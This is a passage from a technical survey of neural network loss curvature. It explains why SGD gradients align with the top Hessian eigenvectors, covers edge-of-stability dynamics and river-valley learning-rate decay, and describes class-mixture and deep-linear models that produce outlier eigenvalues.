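*Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, by Deng and colleagues, extends this analysis to quadratic losses with many steep and flat directions. Let cᵢ be the distance from the minimum along eigenvector i, λᵢ the eigenvalue and κᵢ² the variance of the gradient noise. A step confined to a set of directions S lowers the expected loss only if the learning rate is below

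η_S = 2 Σ λᵢ²cᵢ² / Σ (λᵢ³cᵢ² + λᵢκᵢ²),

with both sums over S. At (0.01, 0.5) in the two-parameter example, this threshold is 0.000077 for the steep direction and 0.4 for the flat one. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between them. A top-only step therefore raises the expected loss by 0.003, while a bulk-only step lowers it by 0.000025.

The thresholds change as the parameters change. If x is well above its typical size, a top-only step lowers the expected loss, which is why the loss in a top-only run hovers instead of climbing steadily. Deng and colleagues prove that when the gap between steep and flat eigenvalues is very large, the top threshold is below the bulk threshold at almost every level of alignment below 1. The result is weaker near convergence because the range of exceptions widens as the gradient shrinks.

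They also derive a critical step size for the alignment itself. Below it, the expected alignment falls at the next step. Above it, the alignment rises, provided that it is not already very high. For one steep and one flat direction with equal noise variance κ², their formula reduces to

η* = 2(λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₁² − λ₂² + κ²/x² − κ²/y²),

which separates growth from decline in the ratio of the average squared gradient components. These are the values for the example with Gaussian noise, at y = 1:

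| x | Critical step size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0020 |
| 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| 0.001 | 0.00018 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

A run with a learning rate of 0.0001 starts far below the critical value, so its alignment falls as x shrinks. The critical value also falls, reaching 0.0001 when x is about 0.0007, the typical size found above. From there, noise replaces the steep component as fast as the gradient removes it.

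When alignment is very high, the next step lowers the expected alignment at any step size, because the flat component of the gradient is so close to zero that noise almost always enlarges it. The alignment therefore tends to settle in a band just below 1, which narrows towards 1 as the eigenvalue gap grows.

With a constant step size and a large enough starting distance, the alignment first falls and later approaches a fixed limit. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and the step size is small, the limit is the top eigenvalues' share of the sum of all eigenvalues. For the earlier example of ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, the limit is only 9%. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, the limit is the share of the sum of squares, which is 99.9%. The shape of batch noise may therefore matter a great deal in large networks. (Real runs may not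 reach either limit, because at a learning rate of 0.01, a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 needs on the order of 100,000 steps to settle.)

Deng and colleagues assume a quadratic loss with only positive eigenvalues and Gaussian noise of fixed covariance. For the alignment results, they also assume that the top block stays a fixed fraction of all dimensions as their number grows. The top block had 50 of 500 dimensions in their simulations, but classifiers have about C outliers among thousands or millions of directions.

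This difference can change the predictions. Under equal noise, one of their theorems guarantees that a large enough step raises the alignment whenever it is below

1 / (1 + (d − k)/(k m²)),

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of top directions and m the ratio of the smallest top eigenvalue to the largest bulk one. With m = 100, this is 0.999 for 50 directions out of 500, but only about 0.33 for ten out of 200,000, roughly the proportions of Song and colleagues' MNIST network. The guarantee then says little about high alignment. The thresholds for projected steps are more robust because they hold for any quadratic loss with this kind of noise, however many steep directions it has.

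### Alignment without noise

Full-batch gradients also align with the top subspace at large learning rates, which batch noise can't explain. The explanation starts with two observations in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021).

Sharpness tends to rise as long as training is stable, an effect the researchers call progressive sharpening. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The effect was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with cross-entropy loss it usually reversed at the end of training. The researchers did not know why progressive sharpening occurs.

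In one experiment, a fully connected network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate η of 0.01, which puts the stability limit on sharpness, 2/η, at 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the leading eigenvector with growing amplitude, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The sharpness then hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run despite short-term rises, whereas on a quadratic surface the run would have diverged.

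In another run, they reduced the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped only at the new limit, so the larger learning rate had been keeping it lower.

### How oscillation limits the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain this by including the third-order term of the loss. Let S be the sharpness, u its eigenvector and z the displacement along u. Then

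∇L(θ + zu) ≈ ∇L(θ) + zSu + ½z²∇S.

The middle term makes the parameters oscillate along u. The last term points toward higher sharpness, so a step against the gradient reduces the sharpness. This term depends on z², so it doesn't cancel when z changes sign.

A loss with two parameters shows the whole cycle:

L(z, w) = ½wz² − αw, with α > 0.

Here w is the curvature across the valley, and for small z it is almost equal to the sharpness. The loss on the valley floor falls as w rises, so the valley gets narrower further down. Gradient descent gives

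z ← (1 − ηw)z

w ← w + η(α − ½z²).

1. While z is small, w rises by about ηα per step. This is progressive sharpening.
2. When w passes 2/η, z changes sign at every step and grows.
3. Once z² exceeds 2α, w starts to fall.
4. When w is below 2/η again, z shrinks and the cycle restarts.

For a general loss, α is −∇L·∇S, the rate at which moving along −∇L raises the sharpness S. The term ½z² becomes ½βz², where β = ‖∇S‖², so the two effects balance at z² = 2α/β.

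Damian and colleagues approximate the cycle by a differential equation with a conserved quantity that determines the cycle's size. With η = 0.01, α = β = 1 and z = 0.014 when w first reaches 200, w cycles between about 197 and 203, while |z| ranges between 0.014 and 4.8. At the balance point, z is 1.41 and the gradient lies entirely along the z-axis, with a magnitude of 283. Successive steps of this size point in opposite directions and cancel.

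Unlike the example, a network has many other directions in which to make progress. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. On this path, the gradient has no component along u, so the decrease in loss comes from the other directions. They assume that only one eigenvalue reaches the limit and that the next is clearly below it.

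The same loss may explain why projected updates change the sharpness. When z is nonzero, the top Hessian eigenvector tilts from the z-axis towards the w-axis by about z/w. The part of the step along this eigenvector therefore lowers w by about ηz². The remaining, bulk part raises w by about η(α + ½z²), more than the full step does. This agrees with the changes in sharpness that Song and colleagues measured under Dom-SGD and Bulk-SGD. They suspected that noise in the top subspace pushes training towards flatter regions, but did not identify the mechanism.

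### Several eigenvalues at the limit

In classifiers, several eigenvalues often reach the limit together, as in Lowell's experiments. The oscillations then interact, and their exact course can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore average over them. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the average of z is zero, so the average gradient is

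∇L + ½σ²∇S,

where σ² is the average of z². The steep term, which dominates the gradient at most individual steps, has disappeared. Requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η gives σ² = 2α/β, the same balance as before. The averaged path, or central flow, then follows the negative gradient with its component along ∇S removed.

When several eigenvalues are at the limit, the covariance matrix of the oscillations replaces σ². In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the actual parameters as one eigenvalue and then a second reached the limit. The loss along the central flow falls steadily. The measured loss is approximately this loss plus a contribution from the oscillations, so it jumps up and down.

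The central flow was derived heuristically and supported mainly by numerical comparisons. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives it a firmer basis by deriving it as the formal limit of gradient descent as a small parameter in the analysis goes to zero.

### Noise and instability together

Under SGD, the sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations. If the gradient noise along u has variance σ_u² and s is the difference between the sharpness and 2/η, the mean square of z changes to

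(1 + ηs)² E[z²] + η²σ_u².

For this to stay constant, s must be negative, because the oscillation has to shrink by as much as the noise enlarges it. For the sharpness to stay constant as well, E[z²] must equal 2α/β. Together, these conditions put the sharpness below 2/η by about

ηβσ_u² / (4α).

With η = 0.01, α = β = 1 and a noise variance of 10,000, the sharpness settles near 175 instead of 200. Batches four times as large would cut the variance to about 2,500 and the gap to about 6. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement with networks trained on CIFAR-10 at various batch sizes and learning rates. Like Damian and colleagues, they assume a single eigenvalue near the limit, and the formula is useful only when the predicted gap is small compared with 2/η.

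Under SGD, either noise or curvature can drive oscillations, so a large oscillation doesn't by itself show that training is near the stability limit. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) distinguishes the two cases using Batch Sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. Noise can make the parameters oscillate while Batch Sharpness is still below 2/η, and progressive sharpening can then continue. Instability sets in when Batch Sharpness reaches 2/η, which can happen while the sharpness of the full loss is much lower.

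In the two-parameter example with batch losses L ± 100xy, no batch has a curvature above about 1,010, far below the stability threshold 2/η = 20,000, so the oscillations come only from noise. The same seems true of the small-learning-rate networks of Song and colleagues, because the networks' sharpness was still rising smoothly when the gradient aligned.

Momentum raises the limit for large batches and lowers it for small ones. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues derived a limit of 2(1 + μ)/η for full-batch training with momentum factor μ. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds a limit of 2(1 − μ)/η for small batches. With μ = 0.9, these limits are 3.8/η and 0.2/η, a 19-fold difference. Meterez and colleagues also found that the stability limit in language-model training depended on the batch size.

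### River valleys and learning-rate decay

The same picture explains why a language model's loss often drops sharply when its learning rate is reduced. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, studied a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowers it quickly. The loss stays relatively high while the rate is constant, but often ends lower than with a schedule that reduces the rate gradually throughout training.

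"Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates: A River Valley Loss Landscape Perspective" compares the loss surface to a steep valley with a river running along the bottom. The total loss is the loss at the nearest point on the river plus a "hill" component for the height above it. The paper proves that, with SGD on such a surface, progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates used so far, while the hill component is proportional to the current learning rate. A high rate therefore moves the model downstream faster but keeps it higher on the hillside. Lowering the rate at the end of training removes most of the extra height.

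*Neural Thermodynamic Laws* reduces this trade-off to a loss with one river coordinate r and one coordinate z across the valley:

L = c(r) + ½a(r)z².

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) treats c(r) as the slow part of the loss and the other term as the fast part. The loss used above for self-stabilisation is the special case where a(r) = r and c(r) = −αr. If a(r) increases downstream, oscillation across the valley pushes the parameters back upstream, towards wider sections.

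On a quadratic valley with fixed noise and a learning rate well below the stability limit, the typical gradient component across the valley is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. Cutting the rate 100-fold would therefore shrink this component tenfold without changing the component along the river. Learning-rate decay should reduce the gradient's alignment with the steep directions, much as switching to full-batch gradients did for Song and colleagues. This account also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that enlarging only the bulk part of each update sped up training.

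Wen and colleagues tested the river valley picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate and measured the loss along the straight line between the checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped between the two checkpoints, as expected if they were on opposite hillsides. When they instead lowered the learning rate over the last 5 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second. This supports the idea that learning rate decay moves the model downhill without crossing the valley. But each test covers only one line through parameter space, and neither shows that the hillsides lie along the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian.

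The main proofs also assume that the river has one dimension and that every other direction is steep, whereas in real networks whose spectra have been measured, a few directions are steep and nearly all the rest are almost flat. The proofs for SGD further assume a straight river with no noise along it. Wen and colleagues suggest that similar results should hold for a river with many dimensions, but leave the analysis to future work.

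They propose that differences in how predictable tokens are create the steep and flat directions. Their example is a model that learns the names of people in different cities, with a separate set of logits for each city. At the minimum, the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues for a city's part of the loss is

1 − Σ_j P_j²,

where P_j is the frequency of name j in that city. If two names are equally common, the sum is 0.5. If one name has a frequency of 99%, it is about 0.02, so the loss is 25 times flatter on average. Uncertain predictions thus create the hillsides, and nearly certain ones the river.

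This adds to the explanation based on token frequency. In the curvature formula of Kunstner and colleagues, a token's direction can be flat because the token is rare or because the model predicts it with near certainty.

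## Models in which class structure provably produces the leading directions

The valley models assume steep and flat directions and describe how training behaves between them. Other models assume data that fall into classes and derive the steep directions from the data. With these models, researchers can prove where the large eigenvalues come from, but only for data much simpler than photographs or text.

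### Two classes, two points

Gur-Ari and colleagues solved a small case exactly. Their model is a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, and each of its two classes is a Gaussian cluster around a random unit vector in d dimensions. They shrank the clusters to single points, μ₁ and μ₂, and treated these as perpendicular, which is nearly true of random vectors when d is large. The classifier has a weight vector for each class, θ₁ and θ₂, so it has 2d parameters. Its loss is

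L = ½ log(1 + e^(−a₁)) + ½ log(1 + e^(−a₂)), with a₁ = (θ₁ − θ₂)·μ₁ and a₂ = (θ₂ − θ₁)·μ₂.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the margins by which the correct logit exceeds the wrong one. The loss depends on the 2d parameters only through these two margins, so the parameters can move in 2d − 2 independent directions without changing it. The Hessian therefore has rank at most 2, and the gradient has no component in those directions.

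With u₁ = (μ₁, −μ₁) and u₂ = (−μ₂, μ₂), and with p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that the model gives to the correct class on each point,

g = −½(1 − p₁)u₁ − ½(1 − p₂)u₂

H = ½p₁(1 − p₁)u₁u₁ᵀ + ½p₂(1 − p₂)u₂u₂ᵀ.

The two non-zero eigenvalues are p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂). The gradient is a linear combination of their eigenvectors, so its alignment with the top subspace is exactly 1 at every step.

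Gur-Ari and colleagues also solved for the path of gradient descent with very small steps. Late in training, each margin grows like log(ηt), where t is the number of steps, so the eigenvalues and the length of the gradient shrink like 1/(ηt). In their real networks, the top eigenvalue also fell late in training, but the curves were too rough to test this rate.

In this model, learning happens in the top subspace because the loss is constant along every direction orthogonal to it. Bulk-SGD would therefore make no progress, whereas it worked about as well as SGD in the deep networks that Song and colleagues studied.

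Gur-Ari and colleagues gave the clusters a small width in simulations with 1,000 dimensions and up to ten classes. The bulk eigenvalues became slightly non-zero, but the gradient still moved into the top subspace.

Biases, which are constants added to the logits, make the two large eigenvalues unequal. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1, so the two points become (μ₁, 1) and (μ₂, 1), which are not orthogonal. When the model predicts both classes equally well, the curvature along the direction built from their sum is three times the curvature along the direction built from their difference, and the gradient lies along the difference. With more classes, Gur-Ari and colleagues found C − 1 large eigenvalues and one smaller one, and the gradient again aligned with the smaller one. A top subspace of C − 1 dimensions would therefore miss most of the gradient in this model.

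They explain this preference by the approximate rule that each step multiplies the gradient by 1 − ηH, which shrinks its components along the highest-curvature directions fastest. But the same rule would eventually move the gradient out of the top subspace and into the bulk. They answer mainly that the bulk is exactly flat and so has no gradient, which is true only if the clusters have zero width. In the full-batch runs of Song and colleagues with small learning rates, the gradient's alignment with the top subspace did fall to near zero. The model therefore explains why a gradient would enter the top subspace better than it explains why the gradient would stay there.

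### Wide clusters in many dimensions

*Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for clusters with substantial noise. The class means have length 1 and are linearly independent, and every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise of variance s². The classifier again has a single layer, with a weight vector w_c for each class c.

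In one of their simulations, d is 1,000 and s² is 0.1. A typical noise vector then has length 10, ten times the length of a class mean. But along any one direction, including those that separate the classes, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, while two perpendicular class means are 1.41 apart.

The theorem has four main conditions:

- The dimension d is large, and the number of classes stays fixed as d grows.
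- The noise variance s² is below some constant.
- The Hessian and the gradient second moment come from fresh data, with at least some constant multiple of d examples.
- SGD uses each example once, with a learning rate of order 1/d or less, a penalty on large weights and a random start.

Under these conditions, with probability tending to 1 as d grows, each w_c lies almost entirely in the span of the top C eigenvectors of its own block of the Hessian after a number of steps proportional to 1/η. The fraction of its length in that span is then at least 1 − O(ε + s²), where more steps allow a smaller ε. The same is true for the second moment. This happens because the weights and the leading eigenvectors all end up near the span of the class means.

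The Hessian's part of this follows from the block formula for a linear softmax classifier, p_c(1 − p_c)xxᵀ for an example with input x. Averaging over the data gives roughly

H_cc ≈ Σ_l π_l q_l(1 − q_l) μ_l μ_lᵀ + terms of size s²,

where π_l is the frequency of class l and q_l is the typical probability of class c on examples of class l. The sum has rank C and its eigenvectors lie in the span of the means.

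The weights reach the same span because each SGD step adds a multiple of one example, which is a class mean plus noise, and the contributions from the means build up. With a learning rate of 1/d, the noise in one step has a squared length of at most about s²/d, so d steps add only about s². The penalty gradually removes the random starting weights.

If the means are perpendicular and the classes equally common, the top eigenvector of the block for w_c also turns towards the mean of class c. For example, suppose there are ten classes and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly. Then q_l(1 − q_l) is 0.09 for class c and about 0.011 for each other class, so the curvature along μ_c is about eight times the curvature along any other class mean.

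This theorem gives C outliers for each of C blocks of the Hessian, not C for the whole matrix. The full Hessian can have up to C(C − 1) outliers, rather than C², because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. In the symmetric case, the C outlier directions with the largest eigenvalues each pair one class's mean with that class's logit, much as in Papyan's grouping.

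The proof assumes the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction. Ben Arous and colleagues extend the single-layer result to a Hessian computed on the training data, but the extension requires on the order of d log d examples.

### Hidden clusters in a two-layer network

The second problem is a noisy version of exclusive-or (XOR), which a single layer cannot solve. The data form four clusters centred on μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular unit vectors. The first two clusters have label 1 and the other two have label 0. The network has one output and a hidden layer of K ≥ 4 ReLU units.

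Alignment now occurs separately in each layer. The weight vector of each hidden unit comes to lie near the span of the top two eigenvectors of its own Hessian block, which is close to the span of μ and ν. Two directions suffice for four clusters because μ and −μ lie on the same line, as do ν and −ν. The output weights come to lie near the span of the top four eigenvectors of the second-layer block, which is close to the span of the hidden layer's responses to the four cluster centres. The error is larger here, of order s instead of s². The weight penalty must also be below a fixed limit, or the weights shrink to zero.

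The four outliers in the second layer are absent at the start of training. For an example with hidden activations h and predicted probability ŷ, the second-layer block is ŷ(1 − ŷ)hhᵀ, so each cluster contributes an outlier only if its centre produces a strong response in the hidden units. At initialisation with d = 1,000 and s² = 0.1, a cluster centre changes the input to a hidden unit by about 0.03, while the noise changes it by about 0.32. At this point the spectrum has one outlier, because ReLU activations are never negative. As the hidden units align with the cluster centres, their responses grow and four outliers separate from the bulk.

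SGD sometimes converges to a poor classifier that fails to recognise one or more clusters. The hidden layer's responses to those clusters stay small, and the corresponding outliers never appear. In simulations, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters the network had learned to recognise, from one to four. The weights still aligned with the smaller outlier space, so alignment does not show that training has succeeded.

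Wider networks are less likely to fail this way. If each hidden unit settled on one of the four centres at random, four units would cover all the centres only 9% of the time, while 20 units would do so 99% of the time. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that counting the last layer's outliers could help decide when to stop training, at least when the number of hidden clusters is known.

In this model, the number of outliers depends on the number of clusters, not the number of labels. By contrast, Gur-Ari and colleagues found only two large eigenvalues when they labelled MNIST's ten digits as odd or even. The two results concern different matrices, one layer's block and the full Hessian, but depth may also matter. In the XOR network, a hidden unit that responds to μ barely responds to −μ, so the two clusters keep separate representations. A network with more layers can give all the odd digits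 similar features before the last layer, which would merge their outliers.

### How an outlier emerges from noise

Ben Arous and colleagues compare the appearance of the four outliers to a phase transition in spiked random matrices, which are noise matrices with a weak signal along a few directions. Suppose data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + r. With unlimited data, the covariance matrix would have one eigenvalue at 1 + r and all the others at 1. With only φ samples per dimension, sampling error spreads the others between (1 − 1/√φ)² and (1 + 1/√φ)². The signal produces an outlier only if r exceeds 1/√φ.

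For φ = 4, the noise eigenvalues run from 0.25 to 2.25 and the threshold is r = 0.5:

| Extra variance r | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap of its eigenvector with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

These results hold in the limit of large d. Below the threshold, the data still contain the signal, but neither the largest eigenvalue nor its eigenvector reveals it.

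This transition is called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who analysed it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Baik and Silverstein extended the analysis to real and non-Gaussian data in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*.

The 2023 theorems assume low noise and plentiful data, so they don't locate this threshold. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, calculate it for the single-layer model. With equally common classes, perpendicular means and all weights at zero, a Hessian block has outliers only if

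s² < √φ / C.

This is the spiked-matrix condition in another form. At zero weights, every predicted probability is 1/C, so the block is a constant multiple of the second moment of the inputs. Each class mean adds 1/C to a noise level of s², so the ratio r is 1/(Cs²). With ten classes, outliers appear once there are more examples than dimensions if s² = 0.1, but they require more than 25 examples per dimension if s² = 0.5. A Hessian computed on too few examples can therefore lack outliers even if the classes differ.

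The gradient second moment has two noise thresholds. At zero weights, the squared gradient for w_c is (C − 1)² times as large on examples of class c as on other examples, or 81 times as large with ten classes. The outlier along μ_c therefore appears at a higher noise level than the other C − 1 outliers. At intermediate noise levels, the second moment and the Hessian can have different numbers of outliers on the same data.

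Starting from random weights instead of zero can add outlier eigenvalues unrelated to the classes. Their eigenvectors point along the random weights and are perpendicular to all the class means. So even in this simple model, an outlier at initialisation does not prove that the matrix reflects class structure.

When the weights start at zero, the C outliers of a block start out equal. Early in training, the outlier along the class's own mean grows and the other C − 1 shrink, while the bulk barely changes. If the noise is slightly too strong for any outliers at the start, the growing eigenvalue can cross the threshold and emerge from the bulk later, even though the data stay the same. The calculation uses fresh data, but Ben Arous and colleagues found similar spectra when they used the training data in 20,000-dimensional simulations.

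### Collapsed features in a deep linear network

The mixture models have at most two layers. Garrod and Keating treat deeper networks with their unconstrained features model. They optimise the free features together with L further weight matrices, using squared loss and a penalty on the size of the features and weights. If there are no activation functions and the penalty is weak enough, every global minimum has full neural collapse, with perpendicular class means of equal length.

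The squared-loss Hessian of one weight matrix in this model is

H_layer = AᵀA ⊗ (average of hhᵀ),

where h is the layer's input and A is the product of all later weight matrices. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, whose eigenvalues are all the products of an eigenvalue of one factor with an eigenvalue of the other. At a collapsed minimum, each factor has exactly C non-zero eigenvalues, all equal. Their products are the C² equal outliers of the squared-loss case, one for each pairing of class means in neighbouring layers, and all other eigenvalues are zero.

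The result extends to the whole network in the limit where the number of collapsed layers grows without bound and the number of earlier layers stays fixed. This requires all blocks of the Hessian to have comparable size and the penalty to weaken with depth. The theorem therefore applies best to networks in which most layers have collapsed.

With ReLU units, the collapsed solution is no longer the global minimum, but Súkeník and colleagues observed in 2024 that training often reaches it anyway. Garrod and Keating prove that the best collapsed solutions have non-negative features, so the ReLUs leave the features unchanged and the results for a single layer carry over. (This uses the convention that the derivative of a ReLU at zero is 1.)

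Garrod and Keating also derive a form of gradient alignment, in which the gradient has equal components along the C pairs of class means that match a class with itself, and none along the other pairs. In a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST with extra linear layers, each of the ten matching pairs accounted for about a tenth of the squared gradient, and the other 90 pairs accounted for almost none of it.

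They present this as an explanation for the alignment that Gur-Ari and colleagues measured, but the match is imperfect because Gur-Ari and colleagues projected the gradient onto the C steepest directions. Here all C² directions are equally steep, so there is no unique top C. C appears only because the researchers chose to describe the gradient using class means.

The gradient here also includes only the part from the data. At a minimum of the penalized loss, the data gradient and the penalty's gradient cancel, so the data gradient equals −β times the weights, where β is the strength of the penalty. The theorem thus shows that the weights lie in the outlier space at such a minimum, but it does not describe the gradient during training.

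### Outliers that mark what a network can learn

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study negative outlier eigenvalues instead of the large positive ones discussed so far. The loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvectors, so a small displacement along them grows. The inputs in their model are Gaussian noise without clusters, and the target depends on only a few hidden directions. They train the first layer of a two-layer network with full-batch gradient descent, using the same data at every step.

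The network starts to learn some hidden directions within a few steps. Others are hard to learn because the average gradient contains no information about them. For example, suppose the target is y = z², where z is the component of the input along the hidden direction. Inputs with components z and −z are equally likely and have the same target, so they cancel in any average of inputs weighted by a function of y. They don't cancel in an average of xxᵀ, which is the form of the Hessian in this model, so the Hessian can contain information about a direction even when the gradient doesn't.

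Montanari and Wang prove that the Hessian after the first few steps has a negative outlier whose eigenvector partly points along a hard direction if and only if the number of examples per dimension exceeds a threshold. They prove this for a single neuron and for wide networks. The mathematics resembles that of the BBP transition, but the proof is harder because the parameters depend on the same examples as the Hessian.

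For y = z² and one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, the predicted threshold is about 6.0 examples per dimension, and with a different activation it is about 3.6. The best known method needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, so gradient descent uses data inefficiently in this case. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate jumped from almost 0 to almost 1 around the predicted thresholds.

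For the GeLU neuron, the threshold rises from about 4.35 before training to 5.85 after ten steps. In this problem, the first steps only fit noise and make the hidden direction harder to detect.

Negative curvature also explains why learning can come late. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −m, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηm. In 5,000 dimensions, random weights start with a component of about 0.014 along the hidden direction. This component grows to order 1 in about 45 steps if ηm is 0.1, and in about 430 if ηm is 0.01. Close to the threshold, the outlier barely separates from the bulk, so learning is slow. In simulations of the GeLU neuron, the network learned the direction after about 100 steps with 15 examples per dimension and after about 300 with 10, but never learned it with 5. Training loss fell long before test loss did, a delay called grokking.

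Only the spectral threshold is proved. The claim that a negative outlier leads to successful learning rests on a heuristic argument, which the simulations support. The outlier may also be temporary, since *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models* (2026) describes related work in which informative negative curvature exists only for a limited period of training.

Unlike the positive outliers in classifiers, which limit the learning rate, a negative outlier provides a direction in which the network can make progress.

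### Where the weights lie and where the gradient points

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the weights align with the outlier space, while Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the alignment of the gradient in deep networks. Neither implies the other. Take the two-parameter valley with its minimum moved to a = 10, b = 1:

L = 50(a − 10)² + ½(b − 1)².

Starting from zero, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes the parameters to (10, 0.01), almost exactly along the steep a-axis. The gradient there is (0, −0.99), entirely along the flat b-axis. The weights accumulate past updates, so they can point in a different direction from the gradient, which depends on the remaining error.

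In the mixture model, the two kinds of alignment are closer to each other because the average gradient is a combination of class means and the current weights. But the single-layer theorem covers the top C directions of each block separately, while the deep-network measurements used C directions for the whole Hessian.

The mixture models also give little reason to expect Dom-SGD to fail. When the classes are equally common and their means are perpendicular, the best single-layer classifier is a combination of the C steepest directions, apart from small errors due to noise. Training confined to those directions could therefore come close to this classifier if the steps were small enough. In the deep networks of Song and colleagues, however, Dom-SGD could stall long before training was complete.

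The difference probably arises because noise within a Gaussian cluster contains no information about the label, so a classifier that has learned the means has almost nothing left to learn. Photographs of cats differ in ways that affect how easily a network confuses them with dogs, and fitting them may require many directions outside the span of the class means. To explain the failure of Dom-SGD, a model would need to include this kind of variation or some other source of progress along flat directions.

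## Depth and symmetry as sources of the same spectrum

In the mixture models, large eigenvalues arise because the data fall into classes. But multiplying a network's layers together can also produce a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones, even when the data have no preferred direction. Most of the proofs concern linear networks, which have no activation functions. A linear network multiplies its input by a single matrix W, the product of its L weight matrices, but its loss isn't quadratic in the weights, so its Hessian still has a complicated structure.

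### How many eigenvalues have to be zero

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, worked out the rank of the Hessian for linear networks with squared loss. Many different weights give the same product W, and moving between them has no effect on the outputs. With d inputs and C outputs, W has only Cd entries, so the Gauss-Newton matrix G has rank at most Cd, however many parameters or training examples there are. If q is the smallest width in the network, counting the inputs and outputs, and the inputs vary in all d directions, the exact rank is

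rank of G = q(d + C − q).

For the full Hessian, with M hidden units in total, the formula is

rank of H = 2qM + q(d + C) − Lq².

They proved an upper bound slightly above this second formula, and found by computation that the formula itself is exact. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of equal width and ten outputs, the two formulas give:

| Hidden width | Parameters | Rank of H | Share of parameters | Rank of G |
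|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89,400 | 11,640 | 13% | 7,840 |
| 1,000 | 1,794,000 | 47,640 | 2.7% | 7,840 |
| 10,000 | 107,940,000 | 407,640 | 0.4% | 7,840 |

As the width grows, the number of parameters increases quadratically and the rank of H increases linearly, while the rank of G stays constant. The two ranks differ because of the remainder R, so they are equal at a perfect fit.

To test the formulas, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann computed whole Hessians in 64-bit arithmetic, on images shrunk to 64 pixels. The formulas matched exactly in linear networks. Networks with ReLU or tanh units had many tiny eigenvalues where linear networks have exact zeros. Even so, they could rebuild the Hessian of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units with an error of 0.002%, using as many leading eigenvectors as the linear formula gives. They proved a much weaker result for ReLU networks, which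 gives about one zero eigenvalue per active hidden unit at a minimum of a network with one hidden layer.

These formulas explain why most eigenvalues are near zero, but not why a few are very large. In the table, G has 7,840 non-zero eigenvalues, and its rank doesn't explain why ten of them are much larger than the rest.

### How depth multiplies curvature

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Depth, Not Data* that depth alone can split the non-zero eigenvalues into two groups. The inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and equal in variance), and the network has to learn a matrix whose r non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) are all equal. After training, G has r² eigenvalues that are L times as large as the next r(d + C − 2r), and all the others are zero.

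A network with three layers, four inputs, four outputs and four units in each hidden layer has 48 parameters. Let r be 2 and the non-zero singular values be 1. In suitable coordinates, each trained layer passes two channels unchanged and blocks the other two. A change in a layer affects the entry of W that links input channel j to output channel i only if the layers before it pass channel j and the layers after it pass channel i.

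| Entry of W | Number of entries | Layers that can change it | Eigenvalue of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| both channels open | 4 | all three | 3 |
| only the input channel open | 4 | the last | 1 |
| only the output channel open | 4 | the first | 1 |
| both channels blocked | 4 | none | 0 |

So four eigenvalues equal 3, eight equal 1, and the remaining 36 are zero. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, all three layers change the same entry of W in the same direction.

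(*Depth, Not Data* uses "bulk" for the group at 1, not for the zeros.)

Deng and colleagues checked the result on synthetic data. With three layers, 10 inputs, 16 outputs and r = 4, they found the predicted groups of 16 and 72 eigenvalues, about a factor of 3 apart. The ratio between the groups followed the depth from two layers to seven, with or without a tanh after every layer. They did not test image classifiers.

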